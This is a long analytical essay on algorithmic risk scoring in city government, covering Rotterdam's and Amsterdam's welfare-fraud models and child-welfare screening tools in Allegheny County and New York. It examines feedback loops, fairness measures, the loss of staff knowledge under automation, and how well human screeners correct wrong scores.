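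This loop's effect on the scores is much less clear. As in the pedestrian example, retraining should correct scores that are too high more easily than scores that are too low. But a thorough search of someone's finances may uncover small mistakes that a quick check would miss. Rotterdam counted those mistakes as fraud, so even a score that was too high might persist.

People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients but only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in the training data, or 0.4%. Yet age was by far the most important variable in the model used in 2020 and 2021, and younger people got higher scores. If earlier versions had also sent investigators to young people, retraining should have added more of them to the data. Perhaps the earlier versions weighted age differently, or the results of those investigations never reached the training data. Lighthouse Reports could not check because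 the city withheld the outcomes on privacy grounds and did not identify which cases came from random checks.

### Who got high scores in Rotterdam

Lighthouse Reports isolated the effect of one trait by changing only that trait in copies of the training data. For example, it made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, then compared how many people scored above the city's threshold. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed it. When the journalists changed all the variables that measure Dutch skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold as people with good Dutch. A combination of traits had a larger effect. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold as a single Dutch man.

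Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7 in the original data, but by only 1.09 when parenthood was the only variable changed. Most of the over-representation therefore came from other characteristics more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher score was wrong. If a group breaks the rules more often, an accurate model will flag its members more often. Lighthouse Reports had no data on outcomes, so it could not compare error rates between groups.

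Even overall, the model wasn't very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks uncover violations in 21 cases out of 100, checking people the model selected would uncover about 32, so about two thirds of them would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little too harsh if the city's figure is right.

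Rotterdam's public audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had criticised the model in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* (“coloured technology”), found that nobody had clear responsibility for the model, that the city had not documented its ethical choices, and that recipients could not tell what part the model had played in their selection. It warned that low literacy could act as a proxy (a stand-in for another variable) and so bias the results. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city put the model on hold in mid-2021.

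Critics disagree about which traits an agency may use. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent commission's advice on the Rotterdam case. The commission would allow age and missed appointments as criteria but not gender, postcode, literacy or number of children. It also argued that more kinds of profiling are acceptable when officials use a review to help people correct their paperwork than when they treat them as suspects.

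### Amsterdam tries to build a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these problems. Smart Check scored people applying for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's model scored people already receiving it. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and can send a suspicious one to an investigator. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would check fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

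The model used 15 variables, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Staff could see how much each variable had contributed to a score. An applicant with a score above 0.56 went on to an investigator.

The training data were 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. As in Rotterdam, they did not represent the people the model would score. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports adds that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

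To test for bias, Amsterdam had to decide what a fair model would look like. The answer isn't obvious, as the figures for the original model show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
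| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last row suggests the opposite. Both can be true because the two groups have different rates of investigation-worthy applications in the data (about 47% and 60%, from the table). When these rates differ, closing the gap on one measure generally creates a gap on another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

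The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. By contrast, the city's caseworkers needlessly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

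### What reweighting does

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. A common version of the method chooses the weights so that every group has the same rate of investigation-worthy cases. The invented numbers below show how it works with 100 past cases:

| Nationality and outcome | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
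|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |

Before reweighting, 40% of the Western cases and 70% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy. Afterwards, both rates are 52%, which makes variables that reveal nationality less useful to the model. The method removes the difference whether it came from biased investigators or from real differences between applications. It also adds no evidence about people the city never investigated.

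In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the model became more likely to wrongly flag parents relative to people without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for example.

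### The live pilot and its end

In a 2023 pilot, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications (from April to July according to the city, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and was no better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

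The extra investigations probably occurred because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, which made the scores too high for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. For example, if half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. A difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in six. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted another 12 months of testing.

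Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained enormous bias. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. In March 2022, a council that represents benefit recipients had called for the project to end, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so an algorithm that screened everyone was disproportionate.

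Smart Check learned from earlier investigators' choices, and it behaved differently when Amsterdam used it on new applicants. A feedback loop did not cause these results. Neither the city nor the journalists report that Amsterdam retrained the model on the pilot's findings.

### Allegheny County predicts a decision of its own

Child-protection agencies have a harder problem with labels because they often cannot observe the harm they want to predict. According to the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), jurisdictions in at least 11 American states were using predictive tools in child welfare. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has one of the best-known tools.

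When someone calls the county about a child, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses the county's records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score represents the estimated chance that the child will be in foster care within two years. Staff use it to help decide whether to open an investigation, but they can override it.

Foster care placements are easy to find in the records, so they are a convenient outcome to predict. But a child enters foster care because the agency seeks a removal and a court approves it, so the outcome measures official decisions as well as danger. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, the county investigates 100 families and ten of the children are in serious danger. If it removes eight of the ten in one neighbourhood and five in the other, a model trained to predict removals will rate the first neighbourhood as more dangerous. The model may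 still accurately predict what the agency does.

The score can also help cause the outcome it predicts. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and the county rarely removes a child without an investigation. A child in danger whose family gets a low score may therefore stay at home, which makes the score look correct. If a family with a justified high score gets good help, that help may prevent a removal and make the score look like a mistake.

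The tool adds the kind of loop that affected the Greens because it uses a family's earlier involvement with the agency. A call that comes to nothing can still count the next time someone calls. The county also has more records on families that rely on public services than on those that pay for private care. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the Justice Department was examining the tool for possible civil rights violations.

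### New York reviews investigations that are already open

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a score at a later stage. Since May 2018, it has used a tool that estimates the chance of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months, according to the city's annual list of algorithms (New York City, 2025). The tool scores every child on the tenth day of an investigation, and the highest child's score becomes the case's score. A quality assurance unit then reviews about 3,000 of the highest-scoring investigations each year.

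A review can change an investigation considerably. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) explains that a senior specialist may tell investigators to take steps they might not otherwise have taken, such as interviewing relatives, calling teachers or consulting outside experts. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers that the algorithm flagged the case.

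The model uses 279 variables, including the mother's age, the neighbourhood, the parents' mental health, and the number and length of calls about a child. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that past involvement with ACS also counts, even if the agency found no abuse or neglect. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother, told The Markup that ACS had investigated her in 2021 and again a year later. ACS closed both cases as unfounded, but she is still in the database. Nobody outside the agency knows whether her record would raise her score, or by how much.

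The records also contain large racial differences. Black people make up 23% of New York's population, but Black children are the subject of 38% of reports and 52% of removals without a court order, according to the NYCLU, the New York branch of the ACLU. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from poverty, the people who make the reports or the agency's own decisions. The model doesn't use race, but according to the agency's technical audit, variables such as geography may partly stand in for it, and the training data probably contained some systemic bias.

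ACS replies that it checks whether the model performs similarly for all racial and ethnic groups, and that staff always make the decisions. Its audit found that the model was better at identifying past cases that ended in harm than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. But according to the audit, a flagged case is more likely to be a false alarm than a correct prediction. This is common when an outcome is rare. If 500 of 50,000 investigations preceded serious harm, and a model flagged 3,000 cases that included half of those 500, about 92% of the flagged cases would be false alarms. A flagged case would still be about eight times as likely as the average case to end in harm.

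ACS has not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether it makes a removal more likely. Its spokesperson said that an experiment to test this was not feasible. More interviews could protect a child, but they could also lead to a substantiated allegation where a less thorough investigation would have found nothing. Because the model predicts substantiated allegations, this unmeasured effect is an important part of the feedback loop. ACS could learn something about it without withholding any reviews, by comparing families just above the cutoff with families just below it.

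### Do these systems learn from their own results?

The four questions from the invented inspection office have different answers in each place:

| Question | Rotterdam | Amsterdam | Allegheny | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score decide whom staff examine? | Yes, alongside random and themed checks | Yes, during the pilot | In part, since staff make the decision | It decides which open cases get an extra review |
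| Do staff record what they find? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do those records shape later scores? | Yes, through yearly retraining | No sign of it | Yes, through the family's record | Yes, if the family comes up again |
| Do unexamined cases stay out of the record? | Mostly, apart from random checks | Partly, since staff could still refer unflagged applicants | Mostly, unless someone calls again | Partly, since unflagged families are still under investigation |

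Only Rotterdam clearly retrained a model on cases the model had helped to select. New York trained its original model on earlier human decisions. The Markup dates the training cases to 2013 and 2014, and Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* gives 2009 to 2017, but both periods ended before the tool's launch. The city reported no update in 2024. An ACS spokesperson said the agency mixes current and past data, which could refer either to retraining or to the information about each family. In Allegheny, any version trained on calls made after the tool's introduction in 2016 would learn partly from cases the tool had influenced.

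### The agencies' case for the tools

Agencies would have to choose whom to examine even without a model. ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can give an extra review to only 200 or 300 a month. Rotterdam argued that it should catch changes in people's circumstances early, because the longer an overpayment continues, the more the recipient has to repay. Amsterdam projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

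Agencies can also argue that officials decide inconsistently when they work unaided. Two officials may judge the same family differently, as Chicago's inspectors did with the same restaurants, or one official may judge it differently at the end of a long day. A fixed formula gives identical records the same score. Amsterdam's comparison found different error rates for different groups of applicants, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency because it did not measure whether caseworkers agreed about the same application.

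A formula can be consistent and still be wrong, particularly if it was trained on inconsistent labels. Trials of child-welfare tools in California have also had different results. Los Angeles County found no increase in racial bias during a trial of its tool and adopted it permanently in 2024. The state abandoned a different tool after a three-year trial and concluded in a report that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias.

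When a city ends a system, the bias in the decisions it was supposed to improve remains. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found bias in their decisions too. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

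## What knowledge does a city lose when it relies on an automated system?

Amsterdam could go back to its caseworkers because Smart Check had screened applications for only a few months, too short a time for them to forget how to assess one. After ten years, the experienced caseworkers might have retired and been replaced by people who had never screened an application themselves.

A city keeps some of its knowledge in files and much of the rest in its employees' heads, often as tacit knowledge, which staff use but have not written down. The city can lose this knowledge even if no one forgets anything, because people leave and newcomers learn only the work they do themselves.

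### Staff stop learning from work they no longer do

In the invented inspection office, one employee used to plan the 50 visits by hand, so she had to find out which buildings had changed hands, which landlords were slow to make repairs and which streets she had heard nothing about recently. Once the software draws up the schedule, she has no reason to find these things out. She still remembers what she knew about Harbour, but that knowledge becomes more outdated every year.

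The clearest evidence of this kind of loss comes from companies. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service firm that used software for its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of property such as equipment. The automation seemed effective, and it became apparent that the accountants had lost skills only after managers decided to stop using it. This loss disrupted both the accountants' daily work and the firm's processes. The staff and the firm recovered, so such a loss need not be permanent.

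*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same researchers and one more colleague, examined why the loss of skill goes unnoticed. It found that reliance on automation in an accounting firm made both individuals and the organisation complacent. Workers paid less attention to what the software was doing, to keeping up their own competence and to checking the results. Both workers and managers may miss the loss, so a city can't rule it out by asking staff whether they could still do the work. The two papers overlap in authors and subject, so they should not count as two separate confirmations.

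Automation can still be worthwhile even when staff lose skills. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial, though he thought complacency had caught his team off guard. Accounting is also easier to relearn than some municipal work, because staff can learn how to value equipment from textbooks but cannot learn about Harbour's landlords that way.

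### New staff lose the cases they trained on

In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software does routine eligibility checks for social assistance, which leaves caseworkers more time for clients. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe this as a success, and it may well be one. In Malmö, similar software let caseworkers hold follow-up meetings more often, and they probably learned things about their clients there that application forms don't contain.

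New caseworkers learn from routine cases. Someone who has read 200 ordinary applications notices when a rent figure or a household's story is odd. A new caseworker who receives only the applications that the software couldn't process has little to compare them with. Goldsmith and Yang do not report how Mölndal trains new staff, so it's unclear whether new caseworkers there lack this experience.

Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that the damage can stay hidden for years. When AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and they hire fewer people. Output holds up for a while because experienced employees still correct it. Rohde draws mainly on software companies and extends the argument to other professions by analogy.

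A city might miss the problem if it looks at average experience, which can rise after an office stops hiring. Suppose an office has ten caseworkers with 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 years of experience, and everyone retires after 33 years. Their average experience is 16.5 years. The office introduces software and stops hiring. Nine years later, three caseworkers have retired and the remaining seven have an average of 21 years of experience. Nobody has less than 12 years in the job, and unless the office starts hiring again, it will eventually have no caseworkers.

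### Decisions move from caseworkers to designers

In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that automation moves discretion from the officials who meet citizens to the people who design the system. They wrote about large executive agencies, but Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot is a good municipal example. Each caseworker used to judge which applications looked suspicious, and Smart Check replaced that judgment with a cutoff. The people who chose the cutoff, the variables and the measure of fairness exercised much of the discretion before the first application arrived.

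An automated system separates the authority to change a rule from direct experience of its results. A caseworker who needlessly refers an applicant may hear about it from the investigator, or from the applicant at the next appointment, and can judge the next case differently. A designer usually learns about the same mistake as one row in a table of outcomes, if the city records it at all, and may not know why the rule failed. The caseworker may know why, but she cannot change the rule.

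Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion among front-line staff, managers and technical experts rather than simply removing it, and that officials often still use their own judgment in difficult cases. In the two Swedish municipalities, caseworkers make the final decision when an application contains inconsistent data or unusual circumstances. They also helped design the automated rules, and they work with IT staff to revise those rules when the software misclassifies applications. The caseworkers' knowledge therefore still reaches the people who can change the system.

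Two other cases suggest how easily this can weaken even when officials keep their formal discretion. Inspectors in Valencia's regional government can override a system that warns of irregularities in public contracts, and they tell IT staff how to improve its indicators. But they found the model's logic hard to interpret and were unsure who was responsible for what. Caseworkers in a Danish job-placement service discussed borderline cases together and could reject the software's suggestions, but they said its scores encouraged them to focus on "easier" clients.

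These are illustrative cases in a conceptual paper, and Goldsmith and Yang do not measure how often discretion survives or what staff still know after several years. Much of the Swedish software also only follows fixed rules, which caseworkers can read and dispute more easily than a score from a model like Rotterdam's, so Mölndal may be an unusually favourable example.

### Suppliers hold knowledge that the city needs

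The engineers who best understood Geolitica's forecasts worked for the company, so police departments could not keep them when it closed. SoundThinking hired those engineers, and a department that later wanted to know why the software had flagged particular streets would have had to ask SoundThinking.

Along with technical knowledge, a city can lose the knowledge it needs to interpret its own records, such as why a field is often blank, what a category meant before the rules changed, and which shortcuts staff take when they enter data. For example, anyone who uses Chicago's restaurant inspections from before July 2018 has to know that they follow an older food code. If only a supplier's analysts learn these details, the city may own every record and still be unable to interpret them. Publishing the model, as Chicago did, at least lets outside researchers study it.

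Goldsmith and Yang warn that a city that treats AI as a technical purchase risks leaving decisions about public values to designers whom the public cannot scrutinise. Private vendors, city IT departments and open-source contributors may each build part of a system, which makes it harder to establish who decided what. The paper doesn't count how many cities have lost control in this way. A small town may gain more than it loses, since it could never have employed its own data scientists. It loses knowledge only if the supplier takes over something its staff previously understood, but it depends on the supplier either way.

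### How much knowledge do cities lose?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has asked public officials about some of these concerns. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 interviews in eight public bodies, conducted between March and November 2025. Two of the eight were the cities of Copenhagen and Helsinki. The others included Italy's national social security institute and the European Commission.

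Officials mostly used generative AI to write, summarise and search documents. Several worried that they were relying on it more and more. Some suggested they might "lose touch" with how the work was done, and one data scientist admitted to being "very dependent on it, more so than I'd like to admit". But administrations with high staff turnover wanted the technology to help them retain knowledge.

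These are perceptions, and the study did not test anyone's skills. If workers often don't notice that they are losing a skill, as the accounting research suggests, interviews may understate the loss. They could also overstate it, because someone who feels dependent on a tool may manage well without it. The interviewees had experience with generative AI projects, so they were probably heavier users than their colleagues. The published quotations give each speaker's job but not the employer, so readers can't tell which speakers worked for cities and which for national bodies.

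Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers something more precise, a model of how institutions lose the ability to question and change a machine's decisions. In the model, an institution's capacity (C) changes from one year to the next as follows:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if staff don't use their capacity)

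If an institution delegates everything and its staff never practise, it loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. It would have less than half left after four years and about 6% after 15. Sahoo concludes that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years.

These figures are not a sound basis for city planning, because the sources cited for the two rates don't appear to support them. Sahoo cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that people lose 10% to 20% of a complex skill each month without practice. A work cited as a study of organisational succession has a title about superintelligence and corporate capitalism, and another, cited for the effects of staff turnover, is about whether diverse management teams help firms expand abroad. The estimates for outsourced public services concern British prisons and the Pentagon, which are national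 institutions, and rely on a 1989 book about privatisation and a five-page magazine article.

Sahoo's arithmetic is also inconsistent. A monthly loss of 10% to 20% compounds to an annual loss of 72% to 93%. Sahoo gives a similar range in one place, but elsewhere converts the monthly figures to an annual loss of 8% to 12%, and then uses 9%.

Sahoo tests the model with slower and faster rates and finds that capacity always falls below the point of no return, after 8 to 50 years. That result follows from the formula, which has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can only shrink and will eventually fall below any threshold. The paper also compares the model with American federal budgets, which measure money rather than knowledge. It reports that spending on prevention fell to $92 billion, or about 52% of all federal spending, in 2024. Those figures imply a total budget of roughly $177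 billion, but the government spends several trillion dollars a year.

*AI Debris* (2026) makes the more modest claim that switching off a system does not restore the human capacity it displaced. It calls the remaining shortage of skilled staff and tacit knowledge "capability debris". The term is useful, but the paper does not add another case, because its evidence includes the 2018 accounting study.

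None of these works followed one city from before it adopted an automated system until after it stopped using the system. Such a study would need to record how well staff did the job at the start, test them again each year without the system, and keep track of who left. It would also need a similar city without the system for comparison, because employees retire and forget things there too.

### Cities also lose knowledge without automation

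Cities can also lose knowledge without automation, when experienced staff retire. Peter Pirnejad, the city manager of Los Altos Hills, California, said of his town clerk's retirement that "we lost 20 years of institutional memory overnight". The town has about 30 employees, so one departure can remove most of the staff's knowledge of a subject. Pirnejad spoke at a 2025 conference of ICMA, an association of local-government managers, which summarised the discussion in *Protecting Institutional Knowledge*. He estimated that up to 40% of the government workforce is at or near retirement age.

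Los Altos Hills responded by uploading its resolutions, ordinances, staff reports and meeting minutes to an AI system. New employees can ask when the town last had a contested rotation of its mayor, or why it adopted a policy, and get an answer with references to the original documents. ICMA also describes how retiring employees can record short reflections on their decisions, which AI transcribes, labels and adds to the searchable archive.

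Automation can also produce knowledge that a city never had. Chicago's inspectors had probably noticed that some colleagues were stricter than others, but the size of the differences became clear only through the work on the restaurant model. According to Goldsmith and Yang, municipal staff in Norway analyse anonymised conversations with the chatbot Kommune-Kari to find out what residents repeatedly have trouble with. Caseworkers who help write automated rules, as they did in Mölndal, may have to explain decisions that they previously made out of habit.

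A city that relies on an automated system should be compared with one that loses staff in the ordinary way and may lack the money or time to train replacements. If an AI archive helps a new clerk find the right resolution in five minutes instead of five hours, the city may be better off than if its experienced clerk had retired and the new one had to search paper files.

Most of the evidence for such benefits comes from the people who bought or sold the systems. An executive of Madison AI, which helped develop the system in Washoe County, Nevada, sat on a panel with Pirnejad and the county's assistant manager. ICMA reports that the county's system saves hundreds of staff hours a month but gives no independent evaluation. Estimates of time saved can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, which Rohde describes, experienced software developers took 19% longer when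 they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a good reason to measure the time saved rather than rely on estimates.

### What a record can hold

Suppose an inspector retires after 30 years in Harbour, and the invented housing office records everything she is willing to tell it. Some of her knowledge will survive better than the rest:

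| What the inspector knows | What the office can keep |
|---|---|
| The city gave a building an exemption in 2011 | The decision, and the reason if someone wrote it down |
| One landlord repairs the stairs just before each visit | A warning, which becomes misleading if the building changes hands |
| A certain smell means damp behind the wall | A description, but a newcomer must learn to recognise the smell |
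| When to give an owner a second chance | Some examples, but no complete rule |
| Tenants on one street have stopped complaining | Nothing, unless she has noticed it herself |

Records preserve facts and official reasons better than they show how someone used judgment, even when a computer logs every decision. Goldsmith and Yang mention a study of subsidies in the Netherlands in which the monitoring system recorded what social workers had decided but not how much discretion they had used. A future employee could read those records without learning which decisions had been difficult.

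Recorded interviews can add some of that missing context, as ICMA suggests. But an interviewer has to know what to ask, and an expert may not realise that something she does automatically needs explaining. An employee may also be reluctant to record her real reasons for a controversial decision if the public can request the file.

Records also go out of date. While the inspector is working, she can correct what she believes about a building each time she visits it. After she retires, her account stays accurate only if someone else keeps visiting Harbour and updating it.

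Employees also need some knowledge of their own to use the archive well. Washoe County's assistant manager, Dave Solaro, told the conference that "you still need to know what the right answer looks like". References help because a new employee can open the document and check whether the answer matches it. They help less when the document is wrong or the important fact was never written down. An experienced colleague might notice the problem, but a newcomer who learned the job from the archive probably wouldn't.

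Washoe County's system creates a further risk because it also drafts new reports, using decades of old ones. If the county adds the new reports to the archive, it will create a feedback loop. The system could repeat an uncaught mistake from one report in later ones, with an official document to support it. ICMA doesn't say whether the county separates AI-drafted reports from older ones.

### How lost knowledge and feedback loops reinforce each other

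The invented inspection office shows how the two problems might combine. Suppose that in a later year it makes 40 visits on the software's advice and lets inspectors choose another ten. The inspectors might follow a caretaker's tip, or go to a street that nobody has visited for a while. The office finds violations in 40% of the visits the software recommended, or 16, and in 20% of those the inspectors chose, or two.

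A new manager sees these figures and lets the software choose the remaining ten visits. If the software's success rate stays the same, the office will find 20 violations instead of 18, an 11% improvement, so the decision is sensible by this measure.

However, those ten visits were the office's main source of recent evidence about low-scoring buildings. Because inspectors didn't choose the buildings at random, the visits couldn't show how common violations were in low-scoring buildings. They could still reveal errors in the software, since a dangerous staircase in a building with a very low score is a reason to check what else the software has missed. The visits were also the inspectors' only practice at deciding where to look.

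Losing only the evidence or only the experience would be less serious, because each can make up for a lack of the other. An inspector who knows Harbour well might wonder why the office never finds anything there, even without new data. An office with inexperienced staff might still notice a series of violations in buildings that the software rated safe. But here both depend on the same ten visits, so the manager's decision removes them together.

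The office may then find that decision harder to reverse. After a few years, inspectors who have never planned their own visits will probably choose worse ones, which would seem to justify leaving the choice to the software. In Sahoo's model, institutions similarly delegate more as their own capacity declines. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes the general danger as a system that makes errors and also weakens the people and institutions that would have caught them. Both papers argue for this mechanism, but neither documents it in a city.

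How much knowledge a city loses depends on what other reasons its staff have to make visits. Chicago's restaurant inspectors still visit businesses with low risk scores, so they continue to gain practice and evidence. Residents' complaints can have the same effect, because they bring inspectors to buildings that the software didn't choose. But if complaints are the only remaining reason for an independent visit, the city will first lose knowledge of the places where residents rarely call.

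Random checks would replace only part of what the ten visits provided. They would give the office better evidence, since inspectors tend to return to places they already suspect, and staff would still practise inspecting low-scoring buildings. But staff wouldn't practise choosing which buildings to inspect, which they would have to do if the office switched the software off.

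## Can staff still catch the system's mistakes?

A city that buys a system to rank people or buildings usually keeps an official who can overrule it. New York's child-protection agency stresses that staff always make the decisions, and Allegheny County's call screeners can overrule their system's score. The protection this gives depends on how often officials notice wrong scores and how often they overrule right ones.

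### What a correct override needs

Suppose the inspection office's software gives a Harbour building a low score. The clerk who approves the week's schedule moves the building to the top of the list, and the inspector finds a rotten staircase. To make that change, the clerk needed information that wasn't in the software's data, such as a caretaker's remark about the stairs. She also needed the skill to see that the remark mattered, a few minutes to think about it, and the authority to change the schedule.

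*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) argues that people who deal with a problem every day know exceptions and borderline cases that no designer could list beforehand. A general rule goes wrong when circumstances change and the input data don't reflect the change. The argument explains why officials might catch errors, but not how often they do.

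The clerk also needs to find out later whether she was right. A reviewer can catch most of a system's errors and still make the final decisions worse. If the software is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the clerk corrects six of its ten errors but overturns nine of its correct decisions, the office ends up with 13 errors instead of ten. She might remember the six successes and believe she was helping. The inspector's report shows her whether a visit she added was worthwhile, but when she cancels a visit, nobody enters the building, so she may never learn that she made a mistake.

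### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best municipal evidence comes from a fault in Allegheny County's screening tool. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of its inputs, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to study what screeners do when a score is wrong.

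The researchers recalculated the score each family should have received and compared it with the one displayed to the screener. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. They left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families with an open case, because the screener had no decision to make or no score to consult. That left 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, with 27,575 records of individual children.

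Screeners took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but the mix of calls it investigated changed. Among families whose recalculated score put them in the highest-risk group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The tool labelled such cases "mandatory", which meant a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

When the display showed the mandatory label, screeners overrode the tool and did not investigate in 34% of cases. When the label was there only because of a wrong score, they overrode it in 43%. They therefore recognised some of the false alarms, but still investigated more than half of the families who had been wrongly given the label.

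Screeners were better at catching danger that the tool had missed than at correcting scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores and for 15% of the rest. Screeners corrected for scores that were too high only in the highest range.

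De-Arteaga and colleagues did not choose which scores would be wrong, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the pattern. The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate and may misjudge a child's safety. Some of its inputs had changed since the call for ordinary reasons, such as the county identifying a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered that information, the screener who ordered it would look more perceptive than she was. The researchers think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

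A screener could also have made the right decision without noticing anything wrong with the score. The researchers think it mattered that screeners could still hear the allegation and open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy showed zeros. Screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff might not do as well, but the study doesn't settle this.

Correcting one family's case did not repair the database query. An official can therefore limit the harm from an error for months while the city remains unaware of its cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted that display and stopped reading the records.

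### Did the screeners reduce racial gaps?

A different team asked how the county's decisions compared with what the tool would have decided alone. The county then told them that its own analysts used different data, partly because the identifiers for individual children in the team's file contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the whole analysis with the data the county recommended:

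| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| The tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main comparison is between the second and third rows. The difference between them remained after the data changed; in the original analysis, the gaps were 9 and 20 points. The tool alone would have investigated many more children than the screeners did, which could have widened the gap by itself. The last row, based on the study's count of children at each risk level, makes that explanation unlikely. With a stricter cutoff, the tool would have investigated far fewer children than the screeners did, and its gap would still have been larger than theirs.

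The table shows that the screeners did not pass on the tool's larger gap. The gap in their decisions was almost the same as before they had the tool, so the table does not show that they were fairer with it. It also can't show which gap was right, because that depends on how many children in each group were in danger.

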